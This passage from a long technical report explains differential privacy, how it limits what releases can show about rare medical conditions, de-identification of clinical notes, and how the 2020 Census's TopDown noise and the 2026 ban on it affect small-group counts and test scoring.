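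These averages are consistent with the 500 wrong removals that people checked by hand, because wrong removals are a small part of a long note. At 99%, a summary of 100 sentences still has one whose clinical meaning has changed, and for a patient with an unusual disease that sentence may contain the clue to the diagnosis. The measure is also imperfect, since its correlation with human judgements on MIMIC-III notes was only 0.40 across the three tools that Aghakasiri and colleagues checked, compared with 0.78 on the Alberta letters.

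Zambare and colleagues looked at how well tools handle names from different cultures and genders, which matters for privacy, but they averaged their figures for clinical meaning over all notes, so the figures don't show how much meaning was lost in the notes of patients with rare conditions. The edX results also looked harmless when measured by the share of students with a degree, and the damage appeared only in the small group who finished.

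A hospital could settle the question for its own test set by having people read every note about the rare condition. Zambare and colleagues cite a measurement in which people de-identified 250 to 350 words a minute. The discharge summaries in these studies average roughly 1,100 words, so at that speed one person could read 200 of them in about 11 to 15 hours.

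## Differential privacy and the smallest group a release can show

When the hospital grouped ages and postcodes, it had to guess which details an outsider would know, and a colleague who had heard the diagnosis could still find patient 1. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, requires no such guess. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the updated version of their paper, defines it as follows.

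Let D and D′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one of them includes one more person. Let M be a procedure, partly random, that turns a set of records into a release, such as a table or a file of artificial patients. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker has every other patient's full record.

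A file of real records cannot meet this definition. Dwork and colleagues consider a procedure that publishes each record with some small probability. A patient's record has some chance of appearing if she is in the data and none if she is not, and multiplying zero by a finite factor cannot give a positive number. The hospital's 2,000 real records would therefore fail at every ε, however it drew the sample. Under differential privacy, the hospital could publish noisy counts, artificial records from a model fitted under the limit, or rewritten notes. It could also keep the records unpublished and add noise to the scores.

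### Noise on a count

The simplest differentially private release is a count with random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. A noise value y has probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|). If one patient leaves, the true count changes by one, so its distance from any published number changes by at most one. The density at that number therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

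The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−εt), so 95% of the time it stays within 3/ε. At ε = 1 that is 3 patients either way, and at ε = 0.1 it is 30. The noise doesn't depend on the count, so at ε = 0.1 the published number for the 20 patients with the rare condition could be 50 or −10.

Each further release uses more of the budget. If every patient falls into exactly one cell of a table, the whole table uses one ε, but thirty such tables at ε = 1 use 30 in total. To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to give each table a thirtieth of the budget, which would increase the noise on each count to about 90 either way. Dwork and Roth (2014) stress in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any method.

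The privacy budget also has to cover all of a patient's stays together. If the hospital applies ε to each stay, a patient with five stays gets only the protection of 5ε.

### How many patients it takes

Differential privacy is defined for one person, but it also limits what a release can show about a group. Suppose m patients in the records share a rare condition. Let p0 be the probability that the release would show a case of it if none of those patients were in the data, for example because a generator invented one by chance.

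1. Remove the m patients one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of showing the case by at most a factor e^ε.
2. After m removals the probability is p0, so with all m patients present it was at most e^(mε) × p0.
3. For the case to have an even chance of appearing, e^(mε) × p0 must be at least 0.5. If p0 is one in a million, e^(mε) must be at least 500,000, so m must be at least 13.1/ε.

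| ε | Highest chance of showing a case that one patient has | Patients needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | about 130 |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 14 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2 |

At ε = 1, the 20 patients with the condition among the hospital's 20,000 admissions are enough for a release to be able to show it. At ε = 0.1, the condition has at most about a 7 in a million chance of appearing, so a test set built with that setting would almost certainly not contain it.

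These numbers are minimums, and a badly designed procedure may need many more patients. They depend only weakly on p0. At ε = 1, a case that would appear by chance once in a thousand releases needs 7 patients, and one that would appear once in a billion needs 21. If the designers add the condition to the generator from a medical textbook, p0 is high and the limit doesn't matter. But the artificial patients would have the textbook's symptoms, so the hospital would learn nothing about how its own patients differ from the textbook's description.

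A release needs fewer patients to get a yes-or-no answer right than to show an unlikely case. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to a learner that must give the right answer for a rare kind of input. If two datasets differ only in that answer, the learner should say "yes" with probability at least two thirds on the first and at most one third on the second, so the probability must at least double. In the simplest version of the argument, the datasets must then differ in at least 0.69/ε records, which is 7 at ε = 0.1.

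This arithmetic helps to explain why training under differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 and Suriyakumar and colleagues found with health data in 2021. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), choosing a model's training settings under privacy, instead of copying them from an ordinary model, can improve the balance between accuracy and fairness but does not reliably remove the unequal loss of accuracy. A common remedy is to train on public data first and then on the private records. According to *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), this can do worse than starting from scratch if the two kinds of data differ enough. A rare condition that public data barely cover is a likely example.

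### Categories that only the records reveal

Adding noise to the counts is not enough to protect privacy if the list of categories comes from the data. In *Almost differential privacy*, Desfontaines gives the example of a survey in which people write in their favourite colour. Ten say green, five red, two yellow and one ultramarine. However much noise the survey team adds to the four counts, the word "ultramarine" in the table shows that the one person who wrote it took part.

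The usual solution is threshold release. The publisher adds Laplace noise to each count and drops every category whose noisy count falls below a threshold T. A category with one member survives only if the noise reaches T − 1, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)). Calling that probability δ and solving for T gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, T is about 12 people.

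The method satisfies a slightly weaker definition, which adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, δ is the probability that the limit of e^ε fails. Desfontaines warns that the failure can be total, because a procedure that publishes the entire database with probability δ, and otherwise nothing of interest, meets the weaker definition. A common rule is to make δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people. For 20,000 patients, a δ of 0.00001 is a fifth of that ratio, which is a thin margin, and for 200,000 it is too large. Lowering δ to one in ten million raises the threshold to about 16.

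In *Differentially private partition selection*, Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2020) worked out the highest probability with which any differentially private method can release a category when each person belongs to only one. The table gives the results of their formula and of the threshold method at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Patients in the category | Chance of release, threshold method | Chance of release, best possible method |
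|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 8 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% |
| 12 | 58% | 76% |
| 14 | 94% | 97% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A better method helps a group of five very little. Counted together, the 20 patients with the rare condition would almost certainly get an entry. If the hospital split them by sex, the 12 men would have about an even chance of an entry and the 8 women about a 1 in 100 chance. A reader could easily conclude that the hospital had seen no women with the condition.

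The hospital can avoid the threshold if it can write the list without looking at its records. It could take the diagnoses from a standard code list and publish a noisy count for every combination of diagnosis and sex, including those with no patients. The published count for the 8 women would then probably be between 5 and 11. This doesn't work for combinations of symptoms, laboratory results and history, because nobody can list them all in advance.

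Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, show that when a person can belong to more than one category, as a patient with several diagnoses does, there are settings in which no single method is best for every dataset. They also found that publishing a noisy count with each category releases fewer categories than publishing the names alone.

### Kinds of case and individual cases

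A differentially private release can show a kind of case that enough people share, but it cannot reliably reproduce details unique to one person. Pooling records from many hospitals therefore helps a release show more kinds of cases, but does not help it reproduce those unique details.

The 20 patients with the rare condition came from 20,000 admissions. The hospital's full ten years of records cover 200,000 admissions and include 200 such patients. Suppose 10 of the 200 are under 30, and 2 of those 10 arrived without the usual fever. Four similar hospitals have the same numbers.

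| Kind of case | One hospital | Five hospitals | Enough at ε = 1 (14 patients)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 200 | 1,000 | Yes, with one hospital |
| Also under 30 | 10 | 50 | With five hospitals |
| Also no fever | 2 | 10 | No, it would take seven |

At ε = 0.1, which requires about 130 patients, even the five hospitals together could not reliably show a patient under 30 with the condition. Each added detail makes the group smaller, so pooling lets a release show a few more details per case but never a complete record. A test set built from the pooled data could include young patients without a fever, but not the particular run of laboratory results that misled one patient's doctors, unless other patients had nearly the same run. If that run makes a system fail, a differentially private test set will reveal the failure only by luck.

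The hospitals have to combine their records before they add the protection. If each released its own data, each hospital's group of 10 patients under 30 would have only an 8% chance of passing the threshold. Privacy loss from separate releases also adds up for patients who appear in more than one. Dwork and colleagues point out that when two hospitals each publish at ε, the combined limit on privacy loss for the patients they share is 2ε.

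Differential privacy protects a group of relatives less than the limit for one person suggests. At ε = 1, the records of four relatives with the same inherited disease can together change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55.

### When the budget is too large to bind

Critics object that institutions set ε so high that the limit hardly restricts anything. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists an ε of 2.64 for Google's COVID-19 mobility reports and 17.14 for the file on persons in the 2020 Census. At 17.14, one person's data could raise the probability that a particular case appears in a release from one in a million to certainty. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a clinical system with an ε of about 13.4, whose designers rejected values below 1 because predictions became close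 to random guesses. At 13.4, one patient's data could raise a one-in-a-million probability to at most 66%.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), who also criticized the census reconstruction, conclude in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that a small privacy budget (ε) ruins the data and a large one offers no meaningful guarantee. With a large budget, they argue, the publisher has to test the release afterwards to measure the risk, which a formal guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. They add that k-anonymity changes every record at risk, whereas differential privacy with a large ε may leave some of them almost unchanged.

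Cyffers (2025) replies in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method, and that ε at least makes the choice explicit. Methods without such a number can fail when a publisher uses them twice. For example, two k-anonymous versions of one dataset can together single out a person.

Cyffers also shows that the same ε means different things for different data. In a survey method called randomised response, each person gives a random answer some of the time. With ε at about 1.1, a yes-or-no answer is true 75% of the time. If people choose among 3,790 emoji instead, the answer is true only 0.08% of the time at the same ε, and reaching 75% takes an ε of about 9.3.

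The same reasoning applies to a long medical record. If a generator has a one in 10³⁰ chance of inventing one exact record, then even at ε = 10 it would take about seven patients with identical records to give it an even chance of printing that record. A large ε can therefore still prevent a generator from copying whole charts. It gives much weaker protection to a short fact, such as the presence of a 19-year-old with the rare condition, and a neighbour needs only that fact.

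Evidence from attacks is mixed. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a person's record was in the data can be right at most 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, but more than 99% of the time at ε above 7. The same paper cites work by Lowy and colleagues in which an ε of 7 or more still gave adequate protection against existing attacks, because real attackers know less than the theory assumes. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary patients, but Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, report that attacks succeed far more often against unusual records, which come closest to the worst case that ε describes. Their remedy reduces the influence of those records on the generator, which conflicts with the needs of a test of rare cases.

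The objection holds for large privacy budgets and short facts. A hospital that needs ε of 10 or more to get a usable test set should still run the test attack on the draft and count the patients with the rare condition separately. It should also publish its ε and say whether it covers a patient, a stay or a word. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies and agencies often disclose too little about such choices. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes a public registry of deployments where a hospital could look up what others have chosen.

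### Rewriting clinical notes

Differential privacy for free text usually works word by word. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods with ordinary scrubbing on 102 real intensive care notes. Metric-DP converts each word into a list of numbers, adds noise and substitutes the word nearest to the result. RANTEXT draws a replacement from a random list that favours similar words. The team used each method alone and after a name-finding tool or a language model had masked the identifiers.

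They then trained a model on the protected notes and tested it on the originals. One task was to decide whether a marked phrase was a drug or a disorder, and the other was to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect answers. For the differentially private methods, it shows the best score among eight values of ε from 8 to 1,024.

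| Protection of the training notes | Drug or disorder | Drug caused disorder |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic protection | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Language model masks identifiers | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Name-finding tool masks identifiers | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Metric-DP alone | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| RANTEXT alone | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Name-finding tool, then RANTEXT | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Language model, then RANTEXT | 0.44 | 0.33 |

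At the lowest values of ε, fewer than ten of the marked links between drugs and disorders survived in the rewritten notes, too few to train on. The scores were also erratic. The name-finding tool followed by RANTEXT scored 0.51 at ε = 512 but 0.19 at 1,024. On the first task, 16 of the 48 private settings scored exactly 0.1854, probably because the model had learned to give one answer to everything. With only 102 notes, small differences between the private methods mean little, but the gap between them and masking by a language model is large.

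Miranda and colleagues recommend masking before adding differential privacy. Their privacy results support this. At high ε, RANTEXT alone left at least part of 76% of the identifiers in the text, while using a language model before either private method kept the figure below 10%. The scores in the table give much less support, since masking first added at most 0.03 to RANTEXT's best result.

The formal protection in this study is also weaker than it appears from the values of ε, because each value applies to a single word. An average note has about 1,050 words, so if the budgets add up, even the smallest setting of 8 comes to about 8,400 for a note, and a limit of e^8400 gives no practical protection. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees weaken above an ε of 10, which is why they measured surviving identifiers.

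Their study tested the notes as training material. In a test set, the system being tested would have to read the rewritten notes, and a wrong word could change the correct answer. The team's definition of an identifier is also a problem for a test of rare cases, because the manual version used as the standard replaces the names of rare diseases and their treatments with placeholders. A method therefore scored better on privacy when it deleted the diagnosis that such a test would ask about.

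## How noise changed small counts in the 2020 Census

Counts are easier to protect than clinical notes, and the best evidence on how noise affects them comes from the 2020 US Census. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for that census after its own attack on the 2010 tables. Tests on 2010 data showed that its new system, TopDown, changes a block's population by about five people on average. An error that size matters little for a city, but half of all inhabited blocks have 23 residents or fewer, and a racial group within such a block may have only two or three members.

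### How TopDown works

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* how the system works for the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts.

1. The Bureau counts the people in every area at each level of geography, from states down through counties and tracts (neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people) to blocks. Within each area it sorts them into 2,016 cells, one for every combination of two age groups (adult or child), Hispanic or not, 63 race categories and eight types of housing.
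2. It adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to these counts and to certain subtotals. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the privacy budget determines how wide the curve is. The Bureau calls the result the Noisy Measurement File. Many of its counts are negative.
3. It replaces the noisy counts, from the largest areas down to the smallest, with nearby whole numbers that are never negative and that add up within and between areas. Each state's total must equal the confidential total exactly.
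4. It writes one artificial record for each person in the adjusted counts and builds the published tables from those records.

Only the second step provides the mathematical guarantee, which does not cover the state totals because they carry no noise. In June 2021 the Bureau set the budget for the redistricting data at ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. A budget of 17.14 applied to a single count would add almost no noise, but the Bureau had to divide it among many counts at every level of geography, so the noise on any one block was large.

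The adjustment in the third step makes the counts more accurate on average, but it pushes small counts up and large ones down. In this invented example, an area has four blocks and TopDown has already fixed its total at 100.

| Block | True count | After noise | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 105 | 100 |

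Block B cannot have −4 residents, so its count is set to zero, which raises the total to 109. Subtracting three people from each of the other blocks brings the total back to 100. The average error falls from 4.75 people to 3, but the three small blocks together gain four people and block D loses four. The small blocks gain because a block of two people can lose at most two but can gain any number.

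A hospital that adds noise to a table of diagnoses will have the same problem. Suppose 2,000 of the diagnoses on its list have no patients, and it adds Laplace noise at ε = 1. If it then changes every negative count to zero, those diagnoses will show half a patient each on average, or 1,000 nonexistent patients in total. If it also forces the table to add up to its 20,000 admissions, it must subtract most of those 1,000 from the counts of diagnoses that patients really had.

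The Bureau could have avoided the adjustment by publishing the noisy counts alone. According to *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022), it required whole, nonnegative counts partly because its other computer systems needed individual records and partly because fractions and negative counts would have confused users, lawyers and judges. They found that most complaints about the quality of the early test data resulted from the adjustment, whose first versions inflated the counts for small areas much more than the final version did.

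### What swapping did before 2020

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, and it has never published the full procedure. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from Bureau papers, court documents and interviews with staff. The Bureau selected households with a probability that depended on how unusual each was in its area. It then looked for a partner household with the same numbers of people and adults, usually in another tract of the same county, and exchanged their locations.

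Swapping households kept the total and adult populations of every block exact, but it introduced errors in residents' characteristics, since a Black family of four could change places with a White family of four. Some older Census Bureau papers also list race among the characteristics that had to match, which would have kept block counts by race exact too. In a 2021 sworn statement, John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, named only household size and number of adults, and Ballesteros and colleagues follow his account.

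The Bureau's presentations led boyd and Sarathy to infer that it swapped between 2% and 4% of households in 2010. Kenny and colleagues know of no published figures for the errors that swapping caused in any of the three censuses. The TopDown program and the amount of noise it adds are public, and only the random numbers are secret.

### How far the block counts moved

Kenny and colleagues measured TopDown's errors in total population without seeing any confidential answers. The Bureau had run TopDown on the 2010 answers and published the results as demonstration data in 2021 and again in 2023. Swapping had left the 2010 block totals unchanged, so the researchers could find the exact error by subtracting the official totals from the demonstration data. Their figures describe the 2020 system applied to the 2010 population. The errors in the real 2020 tables are probably similar, but outsiders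 have no true totals to check them against.

| Source of error in a block's population | Average size |
|---|---|
| Noise before adjustment | 39.1 people |
| TopDown after adjustment | 4.9 people |
| Swapping | 0 |
| People the census missed or wrongly included (coverage error) | 5.5 people |
| Other mistakes, such as placing a home in the wrong block | 1.5 people |

The noise was larger than the population of the median block. Adjustment removed most of it, because block counts have to add up to the relatively accurate totals for larger areas. Using the Bureau's own estimates of its counting mistakes, Kenny and colleagues calculate that TopDown still raised the variance of the error in block populations by about 75%, which increased the typical error from about 5.7 people to 7.5.

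This average makes TopDown look better than it is in the smallest blocks. Coverage error grows with the size of a block, from about 0.4 people in blocks with one to nine residents to 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. TopDown's error hardly changes with size and is typically about three people for the count of one race in a block. The noise is therefore several times larger than the coverage error in a block of eight residents, but much smaller in a block of 1,000. Kenny and colleagues found the same pattern for swapping and warn that users of every census since 1990 should be careful with small counts.

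Errors also depend on whether TopDown measured an area directly. It takes separate noisy measurements for each tract, so tract totals are about as accurate before adjustment as after. It does not directly measure voting, school or legislative districts, so their counts are sums over smaller areas, each with its own noise. Evaluators who can choose which areas to use should therefore use tracts.

### Errors that do not cancel out

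Adding up many areas reduces random errors in relative terms, but part of TopDown's error does not shrink this way. The system overcounted small blocks by two or three people on average and undercounted large ones, as one would expect from the four-block example.

Kenny and colleagues also compared the errors from the two runs. If the errors were pure chance, an area that gained people in the first run would be no more likely than any other to gain people in the second. The correlation between the two sets of errors was zero for tracts, 0.45 for blocks, and about 0.6 for block groups and voting districts. It was highest, at 0.63, for the adult populations of towns and cities. When two independent runs have the same spread, the correlation equals the share of the variation that repeats, so 63% is a better estimate of the systematic share than the 40% or so that Kenny and colleagues get by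 squaring the correlation.

If an evaluator adds up the populations of 100 small blocks, chance errors of about five people per block would partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 50. An overcount of 2.5 people in each block would not cancel, and would add 250 people to the total. If each block has eight residents, the published total would be about 1,050 instead of the true 800.

### Counts by race, and the direction of the errors

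Swapping altered the counts by race, so the official 2010 figures are no longer the truth to compare with. Kenny and colleagues used the Noisy Measurement File instead. Its counts are very noisy, but the noise averages zero. If P is a published count, N the noisy count and t the true count, then

average of (P − N) = average of (P − t) − average of (N − t)

and the last term is close to zero across thousands of blocks. The average gap between published and noisy counts therefore estimates the average error, although nobody outside the Bureau knows t. A hospital that published its raw noisy counts beside the cleaned ones would let outsiders check its adjustments in the same way. Kenny and colleagues could do this only because the Bureau released the file in April 2023, after first refusing to.

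A comparison of TopDown and swapping found that they were about equally accurate for most racial groups, with average errors close to zero. In the largest cities and towns, swapping tended to overcount White people and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian people, and TopDown was less biased. In voting districts and similar areas that were 30% to 70% non-White, TopDown undercounted the total population by one to three people, while swapping did not. Before the Bureau adjusted the noisy counts, the noise was greatest for Hispanic and multiracial people, because counting them requires adding up many noisy cells.

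The finding that swapping and TopDown were about equally accurate is fairly weak, because the error estimates were so noisy that a few squared errors came out negative and the team had to set them to zero. Ballesteros and colleagues got a different result when they ran their reconstruction of swapping on artificial 2010 households in five states. At the swap rates they consider realistic, swapping changed block counts by race less than TopDown did. Their program only approximates the Bureau's swapping, and the households came from tables the Bureau had already swapped, so neither study settles which method was more accurate.

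In Alabama's counties, swapping made its largest errors in the largest racial groups, while a simplified version of TopDown spread its errors evenly across groups. Relative to group size, both methods had much larger errors for small groups. The two were about equally inaccurate in relative terms with 10% of households swapped, and swapping was more accurate with 2% swapped.

Swapping also made tracts look slightly more racially mixed than they were. This was surprising, since moving unusual households should make places look more uniform. But many households stood out for their size or an unusual combination of races rather than for belonging to a local minority. White people were 69% of Alabama's population and still made up 39% of the people in households that the program selected at the 10% rate. Swapping these households with their partners made the tracts look more mixed.

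Ecological regression uses voting district totals to estimate how racial groups voted, and courts see its results in Voting Rights Act cases. Earlier work had found that differential privacy biases these estimates, and Ballesteros and colleagues found that swapping biases them in the opposite direction. An analyst who compares a 2010 estimate with a 2020 one could mistake the switch from swapping to differential privacy for a change in how people vote. A test set that takes its answers from both censuses could contain the same error.

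### The dispute over uses

The loudest complaints were about rates that divide an exact number by a noisy one. A death rate, for example, divides the number of deaths from death certificates by the population from the census. If two of a village's 20 Black residents die, the death rate is 10%, but a published population of 14 would raise it to 14%, and one of 26 would lower it to 8%.

In 2020 Alexis Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery calculated US death rates with the Bureau's early demonstration data and with the official 2010 counts. They found large changes for minority groups in small and rural areas and concluded that the new system would distort what researchers know about racial gaps in mortality. In 2021 Mathew Hauer and Santos-Lozada made a similar argument about death rates from COVID-19.

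Both studies tested older versions of the system than the one the Bureau adopted in June 2021, which had a larger privacy budget and a better adjustment. They also treated the official 2010 data as the truth, so they counted errors caused by swapping as errors of the new system. boyd and Sarathy report this second objection from the Bureau's side, and it is correct for counts by race. But swapping did not change total or adult populations, so the errors critics found in those counts were real.

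A 2022 analysis by J. Tom Mueller and Santos-Lozada found large TopDown errors in rural places. Ballesteros and colleagues repeated it and found that swapping, the older method, also produced large errors there. The critics were therefore right that rural counts are unreliable, but the older data were not much better.

In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues studied the federal grants that school districts receive according to how many poor children live there. They simulated how much money would go to the wrong districts because of ordinary error in the population data, and how much more would do so if the government added noise for privacy. Ordinary error misdirected far more money, and the harm fell especially on marginalised groups. They modelled a possible form of differential privacy, not TopDown itself. Their argument also works best for places the size of a school district. In a block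 with fewer than ten residents, where the census's own mistakes are tiny, noise is the main problem.

#### Noise that users had not noticed

Much of the anger came from people who had not known that the Census Bureau already altered the data. During four years of fieldwork, including 47 interviews, boyd and Sarathy met many users who believed that the published counts were simply what people had answered. When the Bureau announced the change in 2018 and asked which statistics people needed, users said they needed all of them. The Bureau's scientists, who had been adding noise since 1990, saw the change as only a technical improvement. Explaining that the old data also had errors increased the anger, because users felt that the Bureau had misled them.

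In December 2019 the National Academies' Committee on National Statistics brought users together to assess the first demonstration data. Its co-chairs, Joseph Hotz and Joseph Salvo, reported doubts about small areas and certain population groups, about whether counts would stay consistent over time, and about the bias from adjustment. The Bureau found faults in its system through this review and changed it. Many participants still left angry, and boyd and Sarathy say further rounds of test data increased the hostility.

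They see this as a conflict about trust that better statistics alone could not have resolved. That seems right, and anyone who publishes a protected test set could face the same conflict. A hospital may get complaints if it explains from the start how it altered the records, but it will probably get worse ones later if it lets users believe the records are untouched.

The courts have not settled the legal dispute over the noise. In 2021, a federal court in Alabama ruled for the government on procedural grounds in an early suit. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* describes a newer case, in which Florida Republicans object to the use of differential privacy in the 2020 Census and to the way the Bureau filled in missing residents of places such as student dormitories. In February 2026, a three-judge court dismissed the suit because it was filed too late.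 In July, it dismissed a new complaint because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and they appealed to the Supreme Court. In October, the government asked the justices to uphold the dismissal. The questions in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* concern standing, timing and the filling-in of missing people, but not noise.

### The 2026 ban on noise

By then the Commerce Department had banned the method in a June 2026 order (DAO 216-26). The order does not mention swapping or synthetic data, but the Census Bureau interprets it as covering both. Michael Lachanski, the bureau's deputy director for data, told a meeting of statisticians in August that swapping changes the values in protected records and that researchers had long classed it as noise.

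The Census Bureau cites the department's aim of accuracy and concerns that noise had made its statistics less trustworthy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said the aim was to "disseminate more or less what it's collected", according to Hart's (2026) account of the same meeting, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. The Bureau's leaders also argue that users can see when a cell is missing or merged but can't see noise.

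The Bureau's review board issued detailed rules on 31 July, and some uses of random or artificial data survive:

- Staff may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, to model small areas, and to let researchers write programs that the Bureau then runs on real data. They may not publish synthetic records as the final protection.
- Rounding a count up or down at random remains possible if the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee approves it for a particular product, but not for the 2030 Census.
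- Internal files that already contain noise may still feed new products if nobody adds more.
- A set of statistics on jobs and employers will keep its noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in the agreements under which they supply the data.
- Outside researchers who work in the government's secure data centres may use other methods in papers that carry a disclaimer.

#### Objections

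Data users generally accept that the order will make large counts more exact, but they complain that other data will disappear. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. North Carolina's budget office, OSBM (2026), points out that the Bureau developed noise so it could publish more about small places and populations. Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) expects less of the race and ethnicity data that researchers need to study health policy.

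The order may also weaken privacy. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, argue that it moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 Census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. The risk is greatest if the Bureau keeps its tables detailed, because without swapping or noise, records reconstructed from them would contain people's real answers.

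Michael Hawes, the Bureau official who chaired the August meeting, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials there conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish. They also said that the Bureau is not ending any product. A table can continue with fewer rows, so both statements can be true. Hart writes that the Bureau had yet to answer several questions, including which method will replace the privacy budget as a measure of risk.

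#### Delays, and the plans for 2030

The American Community Survey, the source of the Folktables prediction tasks, was the first large survey to be disrupted. On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau said it could not yet give a date for the 2025 one-year tables because it was still working out how to comply. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the commerce secretary to protest against an indefinite delay.

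The tables that the Census Bureau released on 29 October were the first from the survey since the policy took effect, according to Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that helps the public use census data. They cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of supplemental tables, so they do not show how the new methods treat small places. On 13 October the network reported that neither the sample of individual records nor the five-year tables, which cover smaller places, had a release date. The Bureau does not expect a five-year file that fully complies with the order until 2029.

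The Bureau plans to publish test data for the 2030 Census in the middle or second half of 2027, collect comments, and make its decisions in 2028. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that the administration proposed in September 2026 to leave out noncitizens without green cards and to drop the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. If that proposal takes effect, the 2030 Census will not count racial groups, whatever privacy protection the Bureau chooses.

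### Which small groups a test can score

Suppose a welfare agency uses a system to find and enrol people who qualify for a benefit, and wants to test whether it reaches every racial group. In one neighbourhood block, 12 people from one group qualify and the system has enrolled nine of them, or 75%. If the agency replaces the 12 with a census count that is three too low or three too high, it will calculate a rate of 100% or 60%.

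The typical error is about three people whatever the size of the group, so the percentage error is smaller for larger groups. In a single block, a group needs about 30 members for a typical error of 10%, 60 for 5%, and 300 for 1%. Few blocks are large enough for this, since three-quarters of inhabited blocks have 54 or fewer residents in total. Tests that use 2020 data should therefore score small groups by tract or county, where an error of three people makes little difference. No version of the published data is accurate enough for a group with only six members in a tract.

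An evaluator may use census counts as the answers in a test, for example by asking a language model how many Asian people live in a certain block. If noise changed the published count, the model would lose marks for giving the true number. A fair test would accept any answer within the known error, or ask only about areas large enough for the noise not to matter.

Leaving cells blank or merging them does not solve this problem. The *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, a tool from the research organisation Population Reference Bureau, applies different protections to one hypothetical table. The same comparison can be made for an invented town of 992 people, using one table with added noise, one that withholds every count below 15, and one that merges the small groups.

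| Group | True count | With noise | Withheld below 15 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 903 | 900 | 900 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 12 | 8 | – | 22 for C, D and E together |
| D | 6 | 9 | – | |
| E | 4 | 2 | – | |

Blanking or merging the small groups leaves the figures for groups A and B exact, which is an advantage over noise. With either method, a reader who knows the town's total can work out only that C, D and E have 22 members between them. Someone who needs a figure for each group has to guess, and dividing the 22 equally gives 7.3 for each, with an average error of 3.1 people, compared with 3 for the noisy counts.

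A careful evaluator would refuse to guess, and would then have no score for group D. A merged score can be worse than no score. Suppose the system correctly handles the cases of 11 of the 12 people in C, two of the six in D, and three of the four in E. The merged score of 16 out of 22, or 73%, is accurate, but it doesn't show that the system fails two-thirds of group D.

Noisy counts are also more useful than blank cells when an evaluator can combine many places. Suppose 200 towns each have six members of group D. If the errors are independent and average zero, the published counts will add up to about 1,200, give or take 42. Blank cells provide no total unless the Bureau also publishes one for a larger area. Adjustment can make the sum of the noisy counts too high by pushing small counts upward, so evaluators have reason to want the raw noisy counts as well.

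After noise is added, a published zero or nine looks as trustworthy as a published 900, whereas a blank would at least show the evaluator that something is missing. The Bureau could have reduced this problem by printing a margin of error beside each count, as Kenny and colleagues recommended for the 2020 data.

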